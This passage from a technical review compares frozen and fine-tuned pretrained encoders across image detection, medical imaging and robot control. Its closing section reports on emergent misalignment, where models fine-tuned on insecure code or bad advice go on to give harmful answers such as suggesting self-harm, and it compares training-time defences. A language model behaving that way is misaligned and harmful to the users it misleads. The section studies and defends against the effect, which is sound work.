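The choice of encoder mattered much more than fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 64.6% with the smallest DINOv3 model to 87.5% with the largest, but only from 56.4% to 61.4% with DINOv2. The largest DINOv3 model is far bigger than any DINOv2 model, but DINOv3 was also ahead at similar sizes.

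Huang and colleagues altered the test images to find out which cues the frozen features carry. Blanking out half the patches lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on average, while shuffling patches within small neighbourhoods lowered it by 5.6. Accuracy was also far higher when they kept only coarse structure than when they kept only fine detail. They conclude that DINOv3 responds to the overall coherence of a scene, such as its layout and lighting, and that faults in coherence recur across generators more than faults in texture do. This would explain why a head trained on one generator works on others. It would also explain why accuracy in another benchmark was only about 77% on Midjourney and DALL·E 2, whose images closely resemble real photographs in coarse structure.

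### Identifying the forgery method

Identifying which algorithm made a forgery is harder than recognising a forgery, and frozen features do much worse at it. For *DeepfakeGenome*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected two million face images made with 100 algorithms, trained encoders on images from 36 algorithms, and tested retrieval. One retrieval measure averages the features of ten images from one algorithm and counts how many of that algorithm's other images are close enough to the average to be retrieved.

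The tests have three levels of difficulty. The first uses the training algorithms on the same collection of faces, the second uses them on a different collection, and the third uses 65 unfamiliar algorithms on different collections. The table averages the same three retrieval measures at each level, with a maximum of 1. Effort restricts fine-tuning to retain most of what CLIP's features represent.

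| Encoder and training | Same faces, same algorithms | New faces, same algorithms | New faces, new algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, full fine-tuning | 0.942 | 0.889 | 0.707 |
| CLIP, LoRA | 0.912 | 0.873 | 0.644 |
| CLIP, Effort | 0.873 | 0.818 | 0.736 |
| DINOv2, full fine-tuning | 0.934 | 0.882 | 0.487 |
| DINOv3, full fine-tuning | 0.951 | 0.875 | 0.452 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the last column as CLIP generalising while DINOv2 collapses. They fully fine-tuned both encoders, so this comparison does not show how well frozen features generalise. The only frozen encoder they report on the hardest test is CLIP, which scored 0.462, well below its fine-tuned version. CLIP's pretraining still mattered, since a fine-tuned vision transformer without it scored only 0.293.

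They attribute the collapse to DINO's attention to local detail, which they think makes it overfit to the traces of particular algorithms. Another possible explanation is that they fine-tuned the DINO encoders with a learning rate ten times that used for CLIP, which could have damaged the features more. Testing a frozen DINOv2 would help separate the two explanations.

Effort scored lowest of the five on the two easier tests and highest on the hardest, as expected if retaining pretrained features protects against large shifts. But LoRA also limits change to the encoder, and it did worse than full fine-tuning on all three tests. Restricting change helped only when it preserved the right features and still let the model learn the new task.

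Effort's advantage also depended on the type of forgery. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained Effort to tell real faces from fakes made with four older face-manipulation methods. It then reached an AUROC of 0.957 on images from generative adversarial networks, an older family of generators, but only 0.441, worse than chance, on images from closed commercial systems.

### Rice leaves

Freezing a strong encoder gave crop disease classifiers almost no protection against distribution shift. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (Paul, 2026) used three collections of rice-leaf photographs, one taken in a studio against a white background and two in the field. Each model was trained on one collection and tested on another, using only the diseases found in both.

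| Model | Same collection (macro-F1) | Another collection (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, linear head | 0.721 | 0.451 |
| Three fine-tuned convolutional networks, average | 0.719 | 0.436 |

The true loss is probably larger than these numbers suggest. The convolutional networks' scores on their own collection cover every disease in it, whereas the transfer tests have only two or three classes. Four of the six transfer directions have two classes and two have three. If the classes were equally common, random guessing would average

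$$\frac{4 \times \tfrac12 + 2 \times \tfrac13}{6} \approx 0.44 .$$

Both kinds of model therefore performed close to chance on a new collection, even though the convolutional networks were trained with a short version of LP-FT, in which only the head was trained for the first three passes through the data.

Paul concludes that differences in how people took the photographs are probably the main cause, and that the design of the network is not. The results with frozen features support part of this. A linear head on DINOv2 recognised diseases within a collection, so the features held useful information, but the head did not transfer to the other collections. Testing a new head on the shared diseases would show how much of the loss came from misplaced features.

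Stronger random alterations to the images during training raised the convolutional networks' average score from 0.436 to 0.506, with improvements in 15 of 18 combinations of network and direction. Removing everything except the leaf raised scores by 0.066 on average, but this was not statistically significant ($p = 0.062$), so the background is at most part of the problem.

Disease frequencies also differ between collections. Paul tried a standard adaptation method that recomputes a network's normalisation statistics on the new images, and it lowered ResNet-50's score by 0.119 on average. The effect on a network's score was correlated with the mismatch in class frequencies. When one disease is much more common in the new collection, the average features change even if each disease looks the same. Normalising away that change shifts the features away from those the old head was trained on.

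### Medical scans

Frozen features have helped most clearly in medical segmentation, the task of labelling every point of a scan with the organ or structure it belongs to. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) gave a segmentation network both the original scan and the output of a frozen encoder called anatomix. Anatomix was trained on synthetic volumes to produce similar features for the same anatomy under different scanners and settings.

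Training on both inputs creates a new problem. The raw brightness of a scan predicts the labels well within one domain, so the network can learn to rely on it and neglect the frozen features. The method, MaskGen, therefore hides a random selection of input channels at each training step. In the simplified version that Diaz and colleagues analyse, the network sees both inputs, only the scan, or only the frozen features, so the training loss is

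$$L = \pi_{\text{both}} R_{\text{both}} + \pi_{\text{scan}} R_{\text{scan}} + \pi_{\text{frozen}} R_{\text{frozen}},$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability of a case and each $R$ is the average loss in that case. A network that neglects the frozen features does badly in the last case, so training pushes it to use them.

The table gives Dice scores for the shifted test scans. These scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100. "Scan only" is an ordinary network with the same design and training routine.

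| Target structure | Shift | Scan only | Fine-tuned anatomix | Scan and frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs | CT to MRI | 57.4 | 56.8 | 67.5 |
| Brain tumours | New type of MRI sequence | 38.9 | 37.7 | 46.2 |
| Brain vessels | CT to MR angiography | 24.6 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Heart | Milder to severe disease | 63.6 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| Abdomen | New MRI phase | 25.3 | 23.7 | 46.0 |
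| Prostate | New hospitals | 83.0 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

The combination beat both alternatives on all six datasets. The gains were large when the scan's appearance changed and small when the disease or hospital changed. Fine-tuning anatomix removed nearly all the benefit, which suggests that anatomix's stability came from pretraining and was lost when it was trained on one domain. The comparison is inexact because the combined method trains a separate network of 36.9 million parameters, while anatomix has only 5.9 million.

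Frozen features alone were less reliable. On validation scans of the abdomen across MRI phases, they scored 54.7, compared with 60.6 for the best combination. Diaz and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Let $X_s$ be the stable features, $X_u$ the scan and $Y$ the correct labels. If the scan contains information about the labels that the stable features lack, then in every domain $e$

$$H_e(Y \mid X_s, X_u) < H(Y \mid X_s),$$

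where $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains about the labels. The inequality concerns the best possible predictor within each domain, and that predictor may differ from one domain to the next, as it did in the earlier bird example. So the theorem shows that the scan has something to offer, but not that a network trained on one domain will use it correctly elsewhere. The test scores are the evidence for that.

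Chest X-rays gave the opposite result, although the comparison did not involve a distribution shift. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared a small classifier trained on the frozen 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 with fully fine-tuned networks of under 90 million parameters. The seven datasets contained 816,183 images in total. At a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, the frozen encoder's AUROC was about 3 to 5 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100. At 224 by 224 pixels, the gap reached 7.4 points on one dataset. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning wherever the study tested it, by 1.3 to 5.1 points.

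All of these scores are for test images from the same source as the training images. To test transfer, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fully fine-tuned networks on one American collection and tested them on two others. The reported drops were only 0.9 to 2.7 points at the higher resolution. Their exact size is uncertain, because what should be the same network has a different score on the original collection in each of the two comparisons. Even so, full fine-tuning clearly did not prevent transfer between hospitals here. The frozen encoder, which started several points behind, was not included in this test, so it is unknown whether it would have lost less.

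### Test domains in the pretraining data

A domain that is missing from the task's training data may be common in the pretraining data. When sketches are the held-out domain in a leave-one-domain-out test on PACS, the model sees no sketches while learning the task, but CLIP's web images include many. High accuracy then shows that the model kept what it learned about sketches during pretraining, but not necessarily that it can handle a style it has never seen. This matters more for using the encoder on images from a new instrument than for classifying sketches.

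In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this by removing images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and retraining CLIP from scratch. Robustness is judged against ImageNet models, so they made LAION no more similar to each test set than ImageNet's training images are. For example, if the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch has a similarity of 0.70, they remove every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch is above 0.70.

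A CLIP model retrained without close matches to the test images lost accuracy on some test sets but remained accurate overall. Close matches therefore cannot account for most of CLIP's robustness. But the filtering can leave in a sketch with a similarity of 0.65, so the retrained model may still have learned from many sketches.

A follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed whole styles from the training data instead. The researchers sorted LAION images into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings and paintings, then trained a separate CLIP model on each set. The model trained only on photographs was much less able to recognise renditions, so this time examples from the test domain accounted for a significant part of the accuracy. The researchers concluded that web-scale training gives an illusion of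 generalisation to new domains.

The two results are compatible. CLIP benefits greatly from training on images in the same style as the test images, but it does not need near-copies of them. Without same-style images, it still generalises somewhat, though much less than the standard benchmarks suggest. Both studies retrained CLIP, so they do not measure how much DINOv3's performance depends on its Instagram images, which could include output from some of the generators in the forgery test.

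The medical segmentation results are unusual in avoiding this problem. Anatomix was trained entirely on synthetic volumes, so its pretraining data could not have included scans from the test sets. But its designers varied the synthetic images to imitate changes in appearance, so pretraining had prepared the encoder for this type of shift.

### Degrees of shift

Most benchmarks test one fixed amount of shift, which can make a model look more or less robust than it is. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think under Different Degrees of Distribution Shifts* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) evaluates models over a range of shift sizes. The researchers found that robustness at one size could be a poor guide to robustness at another. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, were sensitive to even very small shifts when the downstream task was new to them. On such tasks, pretraining could raise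 in-distribution accuracy but barely improve out-of-distribution accuracy, or even lower it.

Later results show the same pattern. In the deepfake study, CLIP and DINOv2 scored within 0.01 of each other on new faces, but differed by 0.22 when the algorithms were also new. Testing only on the milder shifts would not have revealed this difference.

The generated-image detector based on the largest frozen DINOv3 is just as sensitive to image quality. These are its accuracies on the ten commercial generators after Huang and colleagues degraded the test images.

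| Change to the test images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5 |
| Half the original size | 84.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 80 | 75.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 70 | 69.8 |
| Gaussian noise, level 5 | 73.5 |
| Gaussian noise, level 10 | 55.3 |

At the higher noise level, the detector's AUROC was 0.478, slightly worse than chance. A detector that works on unseen generators can therefore fail on familiar ones after compression or added noise. The coarse structure that seemed to explain its success should survive noise fairly well, so the head probably also depends on features that noise disturbs. This weakness matters in practice because social media sites routinely compress images.

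### Which domains suit a frozen encoder

A frozen encoder is most likely to improve robustness when its features already ignore what the shift changes. Researchers can check this before training if they have recordings of the same object under both conditions. Diaz and colleagues did this by using CKA to compare features from brain scans of the same patients in two MRI sequences. Anatomix's features were more similar across sequences than those of nnInteractive, an encoder trained on far more real scans. Anatomix also led to better segmentation on four of the six datasets, so feature stability was a useful but imperfect guide to segmentation performance.

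The features must also retain the detail that the task needs. In the chest X-ray study, higher resolution helped fine-tuned networks most with small lesions and findings defined by fine boundaries, and hardly at all with large structures such as an enlarged heart. Higher resolution also raised the frozen encoder's AUROC on one dataset from 82.8 to 86.8. Some detail that frozen features seem to lack may therefore be missing from the input image, and higher resolution is easier to try than a new encoder.

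The comparison also depends on the amount of labelled data. When Diaz and colleagues trained on scans from only five people, adding frozen features to the scan-only network raised its score on abdominal organs from 5.4 to 53.4 under the shift from CT to MRI. With the full training set, the gain was 10.1 points. The chest X-ray datasets had between 7,728 and 153,255 training images, enough for full fine-tuning to learn distinctions that the frozen encoder did not provide.

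Variety in the labelled data also matters. The rice-leaf networks averaged 0.60 when they were trained on one of the field collections and tested on the studio photographs, but only 0.37 in the other direction. Training only on white backgrounds does not penalise a head for using features that change in a field. The relative importance of stability, detail and the amount of data remains unclear, because these comparisons come from separate studies with different encoders and tasks, and none varied the three factors independently.

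## Robot control with pretrained encoders

A robot's actions change what its camera records next, so its mistakes affect its later inputs. Image classification has no such feedback, which makes robot control a harder test of pretrained features. The evidence on freezing those features is also more divided than in image classification.

### From image to action

A policy is the function that chooses a robot's actions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, split it into two parts:

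$$z_t = f(o_t, s_t, \ell), \qquad (a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}) \sim p(\,\cdot \mid z_t).$$

At time $t$, the first part of the policy combines the camera images $o_t$, the state of the robot's joints $s_t$ and a written instruction $\ell$ into a set of features $z_t$. The second part, the action generator, turns $z_t$ into the next $H$ actions. In one such policy, a DINOv2 encoder produces 256 feature vectors for each camera image, one per patch, and a small resampler module condenses them to 48. Its action generator refines random numbers into a sequence of actions in ten steps. In one set of tests, the robot carried out 12 actions before using a new image.

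The policy learns by imitating demonstrations, which mostly show situations that a competent demonstrator gets into. Suppose a task takes $T = 20$ decisions, and the policy gets each one wrong with probability $\epsilon = 0.01$ in familiar situations. If mistakes had no consequences, it would make 0.2 mistakes per attempt on average. But if the first mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation in which every later decision is also wrong, the average is

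$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big] \approx \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

or about 2. For small $\epsilon$, mistakes then grow with the square of the task's length. A small loss of accuracy per decision is costly too. With 99% accuracy, the robot gets through all 20 decisions without a mistake in 82% of attempts, but with 95% accuracy it does so in only 36%.

This is the worst case, since policies can recover from some disturbances. In eight trials, Chen and colleagues moved a cup or plate while their robot was working, and the robot completed the task each time.

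### Freezing DINOv2 on familiar scenes

Chen and colleagues tested frozen features on four suites of ten tasks each from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. The Spatial suite varies where an object starts, the Object suite varies which object to move, and the Goal suite varies what to do in one fixed scene. The Long suite, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks and varies all of these. The test scenes resemble the demonstrations, so LIBERO measures performance on familiar scenes.

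The table shows average success over the four suites. The last column shows how well a small network could predict the correct actions from the policy's visual features, measured by $R^2$ (maximum 1).

| Encoder | Starting weights | Encoder training | Success (%) | Action $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | DINOv2 | Fine-tuned | 97.0 | 0.81 |
| Vision transformer | DINOv2 | Frozen | 77.2 | 0.24 |
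| Vision transformer | Random | Trained with the policy | 78.1 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | Fine-tuned | 74.5 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-34 | Random | Trained with the policy | 82.1 | 0.54 |

Freezing DINOv2 removed the whole benefit of pretraining, since the frozen encoder did no better than a randomly initialised one trained along with the policy. Chen and colleagues conclude that frozen features keep much less of the detail needed for action.

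The probe gives only partial support for this explanation. The frozen DINOv2 policy and the randomly initialised transformer had almost the same success rate, although their $R^2$ values were 0.24 and 0.59. The probe also used the resampler's output, so a different resampler might have extracted more from the same frozen encoder. The way the policy reads features strongly affects success. When Chen and colleagues passed on all 256 vectors per image instead of 48, success fell from 97.0% to 83.2%, even with a fine-tuned encoder. The policy has only 48.9 million parameters, which leaves little capacity outside the encoder to compensate for features that do not suit the task. Each result comes from a single training run.

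### Pretrained encoders under visual shift

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested pretrained encoders on shifted scenes. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards instead of demonstrations. A model-based system also learns a world model, which predicts how the scene will change and what reward will follow, and trains the policy on sequences generated by this model. Jones and colleagues used DreamerV3, a standard model-based system, and replaced its small image encoder with DINOv2 or CLIP. They froze each encoder, fine-tuned the last quarter of its layers, or fine-tuned all of it, and trained every version three times.

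In one task, a simulated arm picked up objects from a table. The mild shift used new objects in new positions, and the hard shift also changed the table from light to dark wood. In the other task, a simulated car drove on a motorway. It trained in clear daylight. The weak shift introduced cloud, rain and fog, and the strong shift introduced darkness and fog, with heavy rain in one of two settings.

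Jones and colleagues scored each policy by its normalised return,

$$G_{\text{norm}} = \frac{G_{\text{policy}} - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\max} - G_{\text{random}}},$$

where $G$ is the total reward. Random actions score 0 and the theoretical maximum is 1. A policy that does worse than random has a negative score, so its score can drop by more than 100%.

On the table-top task, the original encoder, trained from scratch, outperformed the pretrained encoders in familiar scenes and under the mild shift, but its score fell by 106% with the new table surface. The fully fine-tuned encoders also failed on that surface, and the arm tended to turn its camera away from the table. The partly tuned DINOv2 did best there, losing 28%. On the driving task, the original encoder lost 79% under the weak shift and 87% under the strong one, while frozen DINOv2 lost 6% and 33%.

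The original encoder was smaller than the pretrained ones and received lower-resolution images, so pretraining may not fully explain why it did worse. Comparing frozen, partly tuned and fully tuned copies of the same encoder is fairer. Fully tuned copies did badly under the hardest shifts, and partial tuning beat freezing in three of the four combinations of encoder and task. Freezing also hurt performance in familiar conditions, where frozen CLIP drove much worse than the other versions.

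Jones and colleagues then measured how well each tuned encoder could still classify ImageNet photographs. This accuracy correlated at 0.92 with driving performance under the hardest shift and at 0.86 with table-top performance. Performance in familiar scenes correlated negatively with both. Each task had only six pretrained configurations, but the pattern suggests that forgetting caused some of the failures.

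ImageNet accuracy is much less useful for choosing between different encoders. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine pretrained encoders, mostly frozen, in four simulated settings. No encoder was best in all of them, and the average correlation between ImageNet accuracy and policy success was −0.02. Policy success correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 on average, with how accurately linear layers could use the encoder's features to recover the state of the scene, including the objects' positions and shapes and the robot's joint angles.

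The LIBERO and driving results therefore conflict partly because the tests measured different things. Precise features for known scenes help on LIBERO, while features that change little with the weather help under the driving shifts. The studies also used different learning methods and policy designs, so the familiarity of the test scenes may not explain the whole difference.

### Conflicting results for larger robot models

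Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are vision-language models further trained to produce robot actions. Studies of these larger models have reached different conclusions about freezing, even on the same benchmark, SimplerEnv, a simulator built to match real robot set-ups.

In *VLM4VLA* (2026), freezing the vision encoder reduced success on SimplerEnv by 21 to 42 points for three models. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with a smaller model that combined DINOv2 with SigLIP. Freezing one or both of these encoders raised success by about 7 to 17 points on familiar tasks, and by 7 to 25 points with new objects and surroundings. Freezing the language layers reduced success to almost zero.

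The two studies differ most in how well full fine-tuning worked. The fully tuned models in *VLM4VLA* scored 47–55%, and freezing reduced this to 13–26%. The fully tuned model in *MAPS* scored only 13.5% on familiar tasks, and freezing raised this to 20–31%. Freezing may therefore help when the training data or procedure would damage the encoder, but hurt performance when the model can learn useful visual features from its robot data.

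The method in *MAPS* replaces freezing with anchoring that weakens through the network. For modules numbered $k = 1$ to $n$, from the first vision layers to the last language layers, the strength of the pull towards the pretrained weights is

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n-1}\right).$$

With five modules and $\lambda_{\max} = 2$, the strengths are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. After each training step, the method moves a module's weights part of the way back if the latest gradient indicates they have moved too far. On SimplerEnv's shifted tasks, this raised the small model's success rate from 8.9% to 35.8%, only about 2 points above the best result with a frozen vision encoder. The gain was 8.4 points for a larger model and 1.5 points for a model that represents actions differently.

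On a real robot arm, average success rose from 40.0% to 72.5% on four familiar tasks and reached 52.5% on shifted versions of those tasks. The paper reports an average of 22.5% for ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted tasks, but the four individual task scores for fine-tuning average 25.0%. Each average covers 40 trials, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain.

Another option is to anchor features instead of weights. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) first tested how much knowledge OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, had kept from the vision-language model it was built on. The robot had to put a carrot on the board that showed a named symbol, such as a traffic sign or a weather icon. The carrot was always easy to grasp, so failures mostly reflected a loss of visual or language knowledge. OpenVLA did much worse than the original model on nearly every type of symbol, but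 about as well on colours, which also appear in robot data. Keeping OpenVLA's middle-layer visual features close to those of a separate frozen vision model improved success under shift by up to 10% in relative terms.

### Learning tasks in sequence with Pi0

A robot in use may have to learn new tasks without losing old ones. Ruiz and colleagues studied this with Pi0, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Pi0 combines a vision-language model with an action expert, a smaller network that generates continuous movements. For each LIBERO suite, they trained Pi0 on the ten tasks in turn, for 10,000 steps each. To limit forgetting, they used experience replay, keeping 1,000 frames from each finished task and filling half of every later training batch with these frames.

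After each task, they tested the model on all the tasks it had learned so far, in familiar scenes and in shifted ones from LIBERO-Plus. This benchmark changes the camera angle, lighting, background, object layout, wording of the instruction or starting position of the robot, or adds noise to the images. If $s_{ki}$ is the success rate on task $i$ after the model has learned task $k$, forgetting over $N$ tasks is

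$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{1}{N-i}\sum_{k=i+1}^{N}(s_{ii} - s_{ki}).$$

For each task, this metric measures the average fall in success since the model first learned it. A negative value means success on old tasks improved.

| Suite | Success when first learned, familiar | Success when first learned, shifted | Forgetting, familiar | Forgetting, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 0.40 |
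| Object | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.017 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.036 | 0.16 |

Replay almost eliminated forgetting on familiar scenes, but on shifted scenes, success on an old task often fell to nearly zero after the model had learned only one or two more tasks. $F$ is low for LIBERO-10 because the initial success rate was low, not because the model forgot less. The last task in a sequence cannot be forgotten, so if success on every earlier task had dropped to zero, $F$ would be about nine-tenths of the initial success rate. That is about 0.16 for LIBERO-10 and 0.42 for Goal, the same as the measured values.

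When the model first learned a task, new lighting was the least damaging shift, and a new starting position for the robot was usually among the most damaging. But in the Spatial and Object suites, the same tasks tended to survive at the same points in training whatever the shift. The average correlation between the survival patterns of two shifts was 0.73 for Spatial and 0.82 for Object. Ruiz and colleagues take this as a sign of a common cause inside the model.

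To look for that cause, they used CKA to compare each task's features just after the model learned the task with its features at the end of the sequence. They replayed recorded episodes because two versions of the model would act differently and soon receive different images. The vision encoder's features changed little, and its CKA scores for familiar and shifted scenes differed by at most 0.02. This gap between scenes was small but consistent in the vision-language model's combined features, and largest in the action expert.

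Training updated all of the vision encoder's weights but only low-rank adapters in the language model and action expert. The encoder's features therefore stayed stable without freezing, while the features of the two restricted modules drifted more. However, CKA on averaged patch features could miss changes in the few patches that show the object. The action expert's features came from the first step of action generation, when they are still very noisy. The recordings of familiar and shifted scenes also came from different versions of the model.

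Ruiz and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the positions of the gripper and the object from the later modules' features. They compared probes trained and tested on familiar scenes, probes trained and tested on shifted scenes, and probes transferred from familiar scenes to shifted ones. The transferred probes did worst in 96.6% of comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. For the object, their median $R^2$ was −1.32 on the combined features and −3.33 on the action expert's, far worse than always guessing the average position. Probes trained on shifted scenes recovered much of the lost accuracy in most cases.

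This fits the misplaced features described earlier, where the information is present but the old head decodes it incorrectly. It does not prove that they caused the failures. The probes were trained without a penalty on large weights, which can make their errors on unfamiliar inputs extreme, and the action expert may use the features differently from a linear probe. The study covers one model, one replay method and one training run.

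### Shielding the backbone from the action loss

Pi0 combines a pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone, with an action expert whose weights start out random. Early in training, the gradients that pass through the expert can therefore damage the backbone's good features, as gradients from a random head do in ordinary fine-tuning.

The simplest way to protect the backbone's pretrained representations would be to freeze it and train only the action expert. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, report 0% performance with this approach, which they attribute to the lack of robot data in the backbone's pretraining. Their alternative, developed at Physical Intelligence, lets the backbone learn about actions but blocks the action expert's gradients from reaching it.

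The method converts each sequence of movements into discrete tokens and trains the backbone to predict them. At the same time, the action expert learns to generate the continuous movements. The expert reads the backbone through attention, which computes a weighted average of the backbone's value vectors $V_b$ and the expert's own, $V_a$:

$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a .$$

$P_{ab}$ and $P_{aa}$ are the attention weights. The stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$, leaves its input unchanged when the model computes an action but treats it as a constant when gradients are computed during training. The method also applies $\mathrm{sg}$ to the backbone's key vectors, which help determine $P_{ab}$. The expert can therefore use everything in the backbone's features, but its loss cannot change the backbone. *FineART* (2026), which uses the method for a two-armed robot, derives layer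 by layer that the gradient of the expert's loss with respect to the backbone's parameters is zero.

When running, the robot needs only the action expert's output. Generating the tokens one at a time takes about 750 milliseconds for one second of movement, which is too slow for many tasks. The extra training objective adds about 20% to the computation per training step, but the model learns much faster. On a table-clearing task, Pi0 without insulation needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance.

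The insulated model scored 0.55 on DROID, a benchmark with a real robot arm, compared with 0.49 for Pi0 and 0.45 for a version of Pi0 that generates tokens. Each score has a margin of 0.09, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. On the four standard LIBERO suites, the insulated model averaged 94.3% and Pi0 94.2%. The gains were clearer in tasks such as putting named objects into a drawer in a room that was not in the training data, where models without the stop-gradient had more trouble following instructions.

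The full method also continued training the backbone on ordinary image-and-text tasks, so its benefit cannot be credited to the stop-gradient alone. With this extra data, a model without the stop-gradient could also follow instructions well, and the data were particularly important for handling new objects.

Later models have adopted the idea. *LabVLA* (2026) uses it for laboratory robots, on the grounds that action gradients would weaken the model's recognition of rare instruments. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes it as a refinement that applies to different action output designs.

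### When the modules after a frozen encoder keep changing

The token loss still changes an insulated backbone, so the backbone is not frozen. Freezing the vision encoder does not guarantee stable behaviour either, because the modules that use its output may change. The theory of feature distortion applies to those modules too. Suppose a frozen encoder gives two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, a trainable middle module computes $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and an action head multiplies the result by $v$. These are the same equations as in the earlier worked example, so training on the single point $(1, 0)$ again gives overall weights of $(1, 0.62)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, although the encoder has not changed.

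The same process could explain the Pi0 results. The replayed frames all come from familiar scenes, so they keep the action expert matched to the combined features of those scenes. Nothing in training keeps it matched to the features of shifted scenes, and each new task can increase the mismatch. Ruiz and colleagues tested neither insulation nor freezing the vision encoder. Freezing the encoder would probably have helped little, since its features were already stable. Insulation would stop the action loss from changing the backbone but leave the action expert free to drift.

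If this explanation is right, the modules where the drift occurs also need protection. One could penalise drift in the combined features, or include altered images in the replayed data so that the action expert keeps training on shifted scenes. Freezing every module before the action expert would also keep its inputs from drifting, but the 0% result with a frozen backbone suggests that this is practical only after the backbone has been trained on robot data.

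## Language models held near a reference model

Fine-tuning can anchor a language model's features (its hidden activations), or only its next-token probabilities, to those of a reference model. The reference is normally the same model before fine-tuning, which has already learned to give helpful answers and refuse harmful requests.

The feature penalty is LDIFS, adapted from vision:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|x_\theta - x_{\theta_0}\|^2 .$$

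Here $x_\theta$ is the current model's activations at every token position in every fifth layer, concatenated into one vector, and $x_{\theta_0}$ is the reference model's vector for the same text.

The output penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL},$$

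averaged over the tokens of the training text. If the reference gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 with the reference first and 0.51 with the fine-tuned model first. It is zero only when the two models agree.

Even a large change in the features adds nothing to the KL penalty if the next-token probabilities stay the same, while a tiny change that reverses an answer can add a lot. The feature penalty depends only on the size of the change in the features.

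A mild KL penalty should still let a model learn new answers. Suppose the training label is a token to which the reference gives probability $q$. With the reference first in the divergence, the loss on that token is lowest when the model gives the label a probability of

$$\frac{1 + \lambda q}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 91% even if the reference considered the label impossible.

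### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. This spread of bad behaviour beyond the narrow training task is called emergent misalignment.

This failure outside the training distribution is unusual because the models answered the unrelated questions well until fine-tuning, whereas an image classifier may never have known the right answers for a new hospital or region. The content of the training data also matters too much for ordinary forgetting to fully explain the change. In one experiment, a model trained on bad legal advice gave misaligned answers to 25.29% of general questions, compared with 0.33% for the same model trained on good legal advice.

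Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier often avoided it. When the researchers trained on medical data instead, early stopping prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

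### Comparing defences during training

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need a defence that doesn't require them to know what a customer's data contain. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared several such defences, including LDIFS and a KL penalty. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with low-rank adapters on four datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples. With adapters, the KL penalty needs no second copy of the model, because switching the adapters off restores the reference model.

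They then asked eight general questions in three formats each, for a total of 24. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Another test measured how often the model gave harmful answers within the training domain. A higher rate is better here because the customer's data train the model to give those answers, and a defence that removes them may simply have stopped the model from learning. A further test used redefined arithmetic. In its first altered tier, plus and times swap meanings, so the answer to 4 + 2 is 8.

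| Defence | General misalignment, legal data (%) | General misalignment, mean of four datasets (%) | Misalignment within the domain, mean (%) | Incoherent general answers, mean (%) | Redefined arithmetic, tier 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.29 | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 30.0 |
| KL penalty | 2.21 | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| LDIFS | 26.75 | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 29.4 |
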